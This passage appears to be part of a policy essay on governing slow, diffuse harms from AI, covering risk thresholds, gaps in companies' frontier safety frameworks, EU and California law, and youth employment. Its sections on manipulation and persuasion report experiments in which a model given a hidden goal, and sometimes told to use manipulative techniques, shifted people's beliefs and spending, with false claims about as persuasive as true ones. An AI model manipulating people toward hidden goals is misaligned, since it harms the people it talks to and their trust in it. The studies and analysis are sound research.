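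This answer works for systems with a boundary, an owner and a loss that people agree on, such as a hospital, a bank or a benefits office. It does much less for case (c), in which people gradually lose influence over the institutions that govern them. An analyst would have to draw a control structure for a whole government, where people disagree about what counts as a loss. One minister might call it progress when officials stop reviewing routine decisions. STPA would at least make the analyst write down what information should reach the public and who could reverse a decision. But it would not measure how much influence people still have, so for the largest slow harms the difficulty becomes measuring influence over the state rather than the capabilities of a model.

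A developer also cannot analyse every use of a general-purpose model, since the same model may be built into both a language course and a legal assistant. The organisations that deploy AI would therefore have to do most of this work, and a developer's safety framework does not bind them.

### Starting from the risk people will accept

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, argues that companies proceed in the wrong order and should set a risk threshold before choosing the limits and safeguards that keep risk below it. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor design to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. An AI company that names a dangerous ability without giving a probability has not said how safe it intends to be. Under ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, organisations should also consider how they will account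 for combinations and sequences of risks, and slow harms tend to be missed at this step.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) show how risk thresholds could work alongside capability thresholds. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a certain attack. Researchers then use a risk model (also called a threat model) to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. Evaluators still test abilities in daily use, but the risk limit and risk model give a reason for setting the capability threshold at that level.

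Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand AI systems poorly, and knowledge is split between companies, which know the models, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points. A company under a strict limit also has a motive to produce low estimates. People also disagree about how much risk to tolerate. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable probabilities range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

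Whether slow harms count depends on how the regulator defines the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits on AI companies may be most justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no other developer can be held responsible. One of their example definitions covers only direct effects, so it would exclude workers displaced by AI. They say regulators should not neglect discrimination or societal disruption just because these are hard to measure, but someone would first have to devise the measures.

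A limit that applies separately to each model would also miss accumulation. Suppose each model may add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If fifty models are exactly at this limit and their risks are independent, the combined chance is about 1 in 200 per year. American regulators of rocket launches faced a smaller version of this problem when they set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator could also set a combined limit, but it would have to divide the allowance among competing companies. It would also have to decide whether to measure a new model's added risk against a world without AI or against one that already contains its rivals' models, where every addition would look small.

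SaferAI is right to criticize companies that don't state how much risk they will tolerate. For slow harms, though, its approach replaces assessing what a model can do with estimating how likely a social outcome is, which is harder. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a civil service.

### Whether there is time to respond

Karnofsky illustrates the fourth premise with fraud. If criminals started using a capable model for large-scale fraud, early losses might lead banks to spend more on detection, partly using the same kind of AI, before total losses grew very large. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another reason to expect time to respond. For high-stakes tasks such as predicting crime or child abuse, most organisations still use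 simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are harder to trust.

Slow harms give people time to act, but few people have a reason to. Fraud is a favourable example for Karnofsky because banks bear many of the losses themselves, see them in their accounts and can afford to act. When a hospital misses a tumour, the patient doesn't know that the radiologists' skill has been declining, and the managers who could find out have little reason to look because they are saving money.

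Pandemics show how little governments may do even with clear warnings. In 2019, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least eleven high-level panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic.

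The harm may also weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond, as Bales and Kulveit and colleagues argue. The invented society from earlier, which loses a net 2 of its 100 points of resilience per period, shows how much this could matter. If a remedy always takes 10 periods to put in place, the society can wait until period 40, when it has 20 points and 10 periods left. But if weaker institutions act more slowly, a remedy might take 10 periods at 100 points, 20 periods at 50 points, and so on in inverse proportion. The society must then start by period 27, when it has 46 points and 23 periods left and the remedy takes almost 22 periods. It has about a third less time to decide, even though the damage is no faster.

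So the fourth premise holds for harms that leave the responders intact and give them a reason to act. It is weakest for harms to courts, the press or the civil service, because nobody appears to have measured how well these institutions can recover.

### Letting resilience carry the load

Some writers would focus mainly on strengthening society's defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify restrictions on what companies may release. They accept that attackers do not face the organisational delays that slow the adoption of new technology in hospitals and banks, but they would rather limit what attackers can achieve than restrict releases. In the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that release restrictions burden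 toolmakers for other people's crimes and deprive the public of useful products.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky mainly about sudden harms, where he wants safeguards on the model and they want stronger defences around it. Their positions on slow harms are close, since both rely on institutions that notice a problem and deal with it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in this. They blame a sluggish American federal government, and they think measures against AI companies are easier to justify than measures that affect society at large. They warn that governments that do not invest may later have to adopt more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

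Goemans and colleagues see resilience as a complement to controls on models and companies, because those controls will sometimes fail and may take years to mature. This seems safer than relying on resilience alone. A society that screens orders for synthetic DNA is better protected against an AI-assisted biological attack, but it still benefits if the model refuses to help. The argument for resilience alone is stronger for slow harms, where the model's abilities may hardly matter.

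Resilience needs measurement too. Goemans and colleagues note that it is difficult to establish even a baseline for the effects of widespread use, let alone a forecast. Resilience also doesn't bind anyone the way a threshold is meant to. If a country's health ministry doesn't pay for the test scans, radiologists in all its hospitals may lose their skill without any company breaking a promise. A government could make its own if-then commitment, such as restoring double reading wherever radiologists miss more than a tenth of the known tumours, but it would have to start collecting the figures before the radiologists' skill declined.

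## What the frameworks and the law cover in practice

Governments and AI companies can make a promise like that only about harms they have decided to watch for. Most companies watch for a short list of dangers, few of which develop slowly.

### Which harms the frameworks leave out

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) matched each risk that OpenAI's April 2025 framework prioritises for evaluation to a subdomain of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 subdomains. Only three subdomains contained a prioritised risk. Another three received some research, and the remaining 18 had neither. Those 18 include overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, rising inequality and the centralisation of power, which are close to the slow harms in this debate.

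The count depends partly on judgment. Coggins and colleagues credit the framework with some coverage of "governance failure" because OpenAI tests whether AI research might outrun its oversight, and with some research on "competitive dynamics" because a clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. Another reader might classify either one differently. The count also covers only one document. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and several other problems outside the framework, although the framework sets out no safeguards for what those tests might find.

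A bigger limitation is that every subdomain counts equally, so toxic content is given as much weight as weapons. Alexander Saeri, one of the researchers, has since helped to rank the subdomains. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the same 24 subdomains over three anonymous rounds and read one another's reasons as they went. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information. OpenAI's framework includes tests for parts of two of these, but has nothing on centralised power or false information. Even with practical mitigations, the experts gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Three of the five are largely slow: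 environmental harm, centralised power, and inequality and unemployment.

The percentages deserve little weight. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in losses, which the overcharging in case (b) would reach in four months. The experts also gave all 24 risks, even toxic content, a more than 5 per cent chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place, so either the bar was too low or they were reluctant to give small numbers. The ranking is more useful, and it suggests that "three out of 24" understates how much of the serious risk OpenAI covers and that some of its largest omissions are slow harms.

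Other companies have similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies for SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent. These totals are weak evidence about slow harms, because many of the criteria concern matters such as audits and information security. But nine of the 12 companies track only two to four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for choosing risks but don't explain which criteria the excluded risks fail.

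No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list. This matters for slow harms, which may become apparent only after people have used AI for years. The scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

The narrow scope is partly deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the frameworks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as methods for managing large-scale risks to public safety and national security. Saeri and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has catalogued threats from algorithmic bias to loss of control. So the frameworks mostly leave out slow harms, with harmful manipulation as the main exception.

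### Whether manipulation can have a threshold

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded persuasion and its other tracked risks from low to critical. The company later rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion and released it. When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, it said it would rely on rules, such as a ban on using its models for political campaigning, and on monitoring after release.

Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to remove manipulation and disinformation from its list of critical risks, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which summarises reporting by *Fortune*. Courtney Radsch, who researches AI ethics, called the new framework arrogant and warned about the effects on children and people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher thought OpenAI's approach was reasonable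 because disinformation risks are hard to assess before release.

OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The other three categories are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each has three graded tiers. The entry for manipulation refers to "this risk tier" but doesn't define one. OpenAI does not yet estimate the probability or severity of this harm, and it calls its approach exploratory.

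OpenAI argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, since coordinated accounts would leave traces in usage records that no test of the model could reveal. But OpenAI does not say how much manipulation would lead it to act, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept to any standard.

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technology, thinks the law brought the category back. His *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, July 2026) compares the risks that four AI companies chose for themselves with those that regulators chose for them. He suggests that companies tend to keep a risk in their own frameworks if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if managing it doesn't put them at too much of a disadvantage against competitors.

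Maynard wrote his paper by spending three days reworking a draft from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so its claims need checking. His account of persuasion matches OpenAI's documents, and OpenAI says it wrote the later of its two frameworks to meet legal requirements. Two of his four filters, measurability and severity, are also among OpenAI's published criteria. The other two, auditability and competitive cost, are harder to confirm because neither framework gives them as reasons to exclude a risk. Google DeepMind is an exception to the pattern because it added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but that was two months after the EU published a code that specified the same risk.

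Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques. Other participants read one-sided information cards. Everyone then rated their beliefs again and chose whether to act on them, including with money.

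The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, which makes a threshold harder to apply. Companies can run automated tests for biological weapons capabilities on every model, and counting manipulative techniques would have been the obvious equivalent. Without such a proxy, evaluators may need large human trials for each new model, and a result from Britain may not hold in India.

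Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation experiments tested for mild harms because inflicting serious ones would be unethical, and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed evaluating AI in three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and what widespread use does to society. The manipulation experiments cover only the first two, so Google DeepMind still has to judge the third when deciding whether a model could cause severe harm.

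### What the persuasion experiments measured

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with some of the most persuasive people they could find. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, the persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI system that had beaten them.

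| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

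These results weaken the objection that nobody can measure persuasion. A company could set a threshold at "more persuasive than expert humans in text", and AI systems from 2025 and 2026 would on average have crossed it. AI's advantage might be even larger under the cost-effectiveness trigger that Karnofsky proposed for the Carnegie Endowment, since the canvassers earned £140 an hour. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and holding a stranger's attention for 14 minutes would be much harder in an ordinary campaign. It is also unclear which safeguard a company should apply once a system crosses the threshold, because the experiments measured effects on individuals and not on a society.

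Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after a single conversation. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it.

A rough calculation shows how much the total shift in someone's attitude depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Suppose the effect of one conversation fades at a constant rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, or about 17 per cent a month, and someone has one such conversation every month. If each conversation only restores the effect to 12.9 points, that person's attitude stays between 10.7 and 12.9 points from where it began. If each conversation adds its full effect to whatever remains, the shift approaches 74 points. The shift could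 also be close to zero if people tire of the argument or hear an equally persuasive system argue the other side.

Researchers could settle part of this question by repeating the conversations for a year, but they would still need to know how many people talk to such systems and whose views the systems promote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access, the companies supplying the models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A capability threshold for persuasion is therefore feasible, but it would cover only part of the harm.

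### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, including negative effects on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which specifies four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also requires them to look for other risks. Its examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power.

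OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the code, covers only the same four risks. OpenAI may have considered others in unpublished documents, but on the public evidence, the duty to look for further risks has added none to its list.

The rules for updating risk reports are also better suited to sudden changes in capability. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. A slow harm could grow meanwhile, because more people may come to depend on the same model. However, for models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI promises an update if the way they are used materially increases the risk. This could cover slow harms, but only if someone measures the effects of use.

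Regulators could draw on a longer list of risks. In 2024, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk from general-purpose AI. These include harms to democracy and the economy, concentrated power and irreversible change. Most of the categories would be hard to turn into a capability threshold. A regulator could still ask each company to explain why it had left a category out. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had not explained their omissions.

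California's law on frontier AI is much narrower. Its limits are close to those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and also apply to a single incident, so it would not cover a year of small overcharges, however large the total. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it has nothing to enforce on slow harms if the company has promised nothing about them.

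Britain's AI Security Institute has a societal resilience programme that studies the effects of widespread AI use as well as what models can do. The programme is probably better suited to finding slow harms than a company's pre-release tests. The institute can publish its findings but cannot make a company respond. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who assigned most responsibility to AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

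### Fewer jobs for young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have used American payroll records to study whether AI is reducing employment. Their first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), put employment in the young group 19 per cent below that of its peers.

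If AI is responsible, the harm is diffuse and possibly cumulative. Each firm hires slightly fewer graduates, and those who miss out on a first job may lack the experience they need for the next. Evaluators can test whether a model writes good software, but no test would have revealed this harm, because it depends on whether employers use the model to replace junior programmers or to give them more ambitious work.

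There are other explanations. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI. The Stanford economists try to separate these causes by comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm, since a general hiring freeze would affect both groups. This works less well if a firm specifically cuts junior programmers because it hired too many of them in 2021.

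A government could help these young people find work without establishing the cause. It would need much better evidence before requiring an AI company to pay for that help or restrict a model, and even then it might not know which company's model was responsible.
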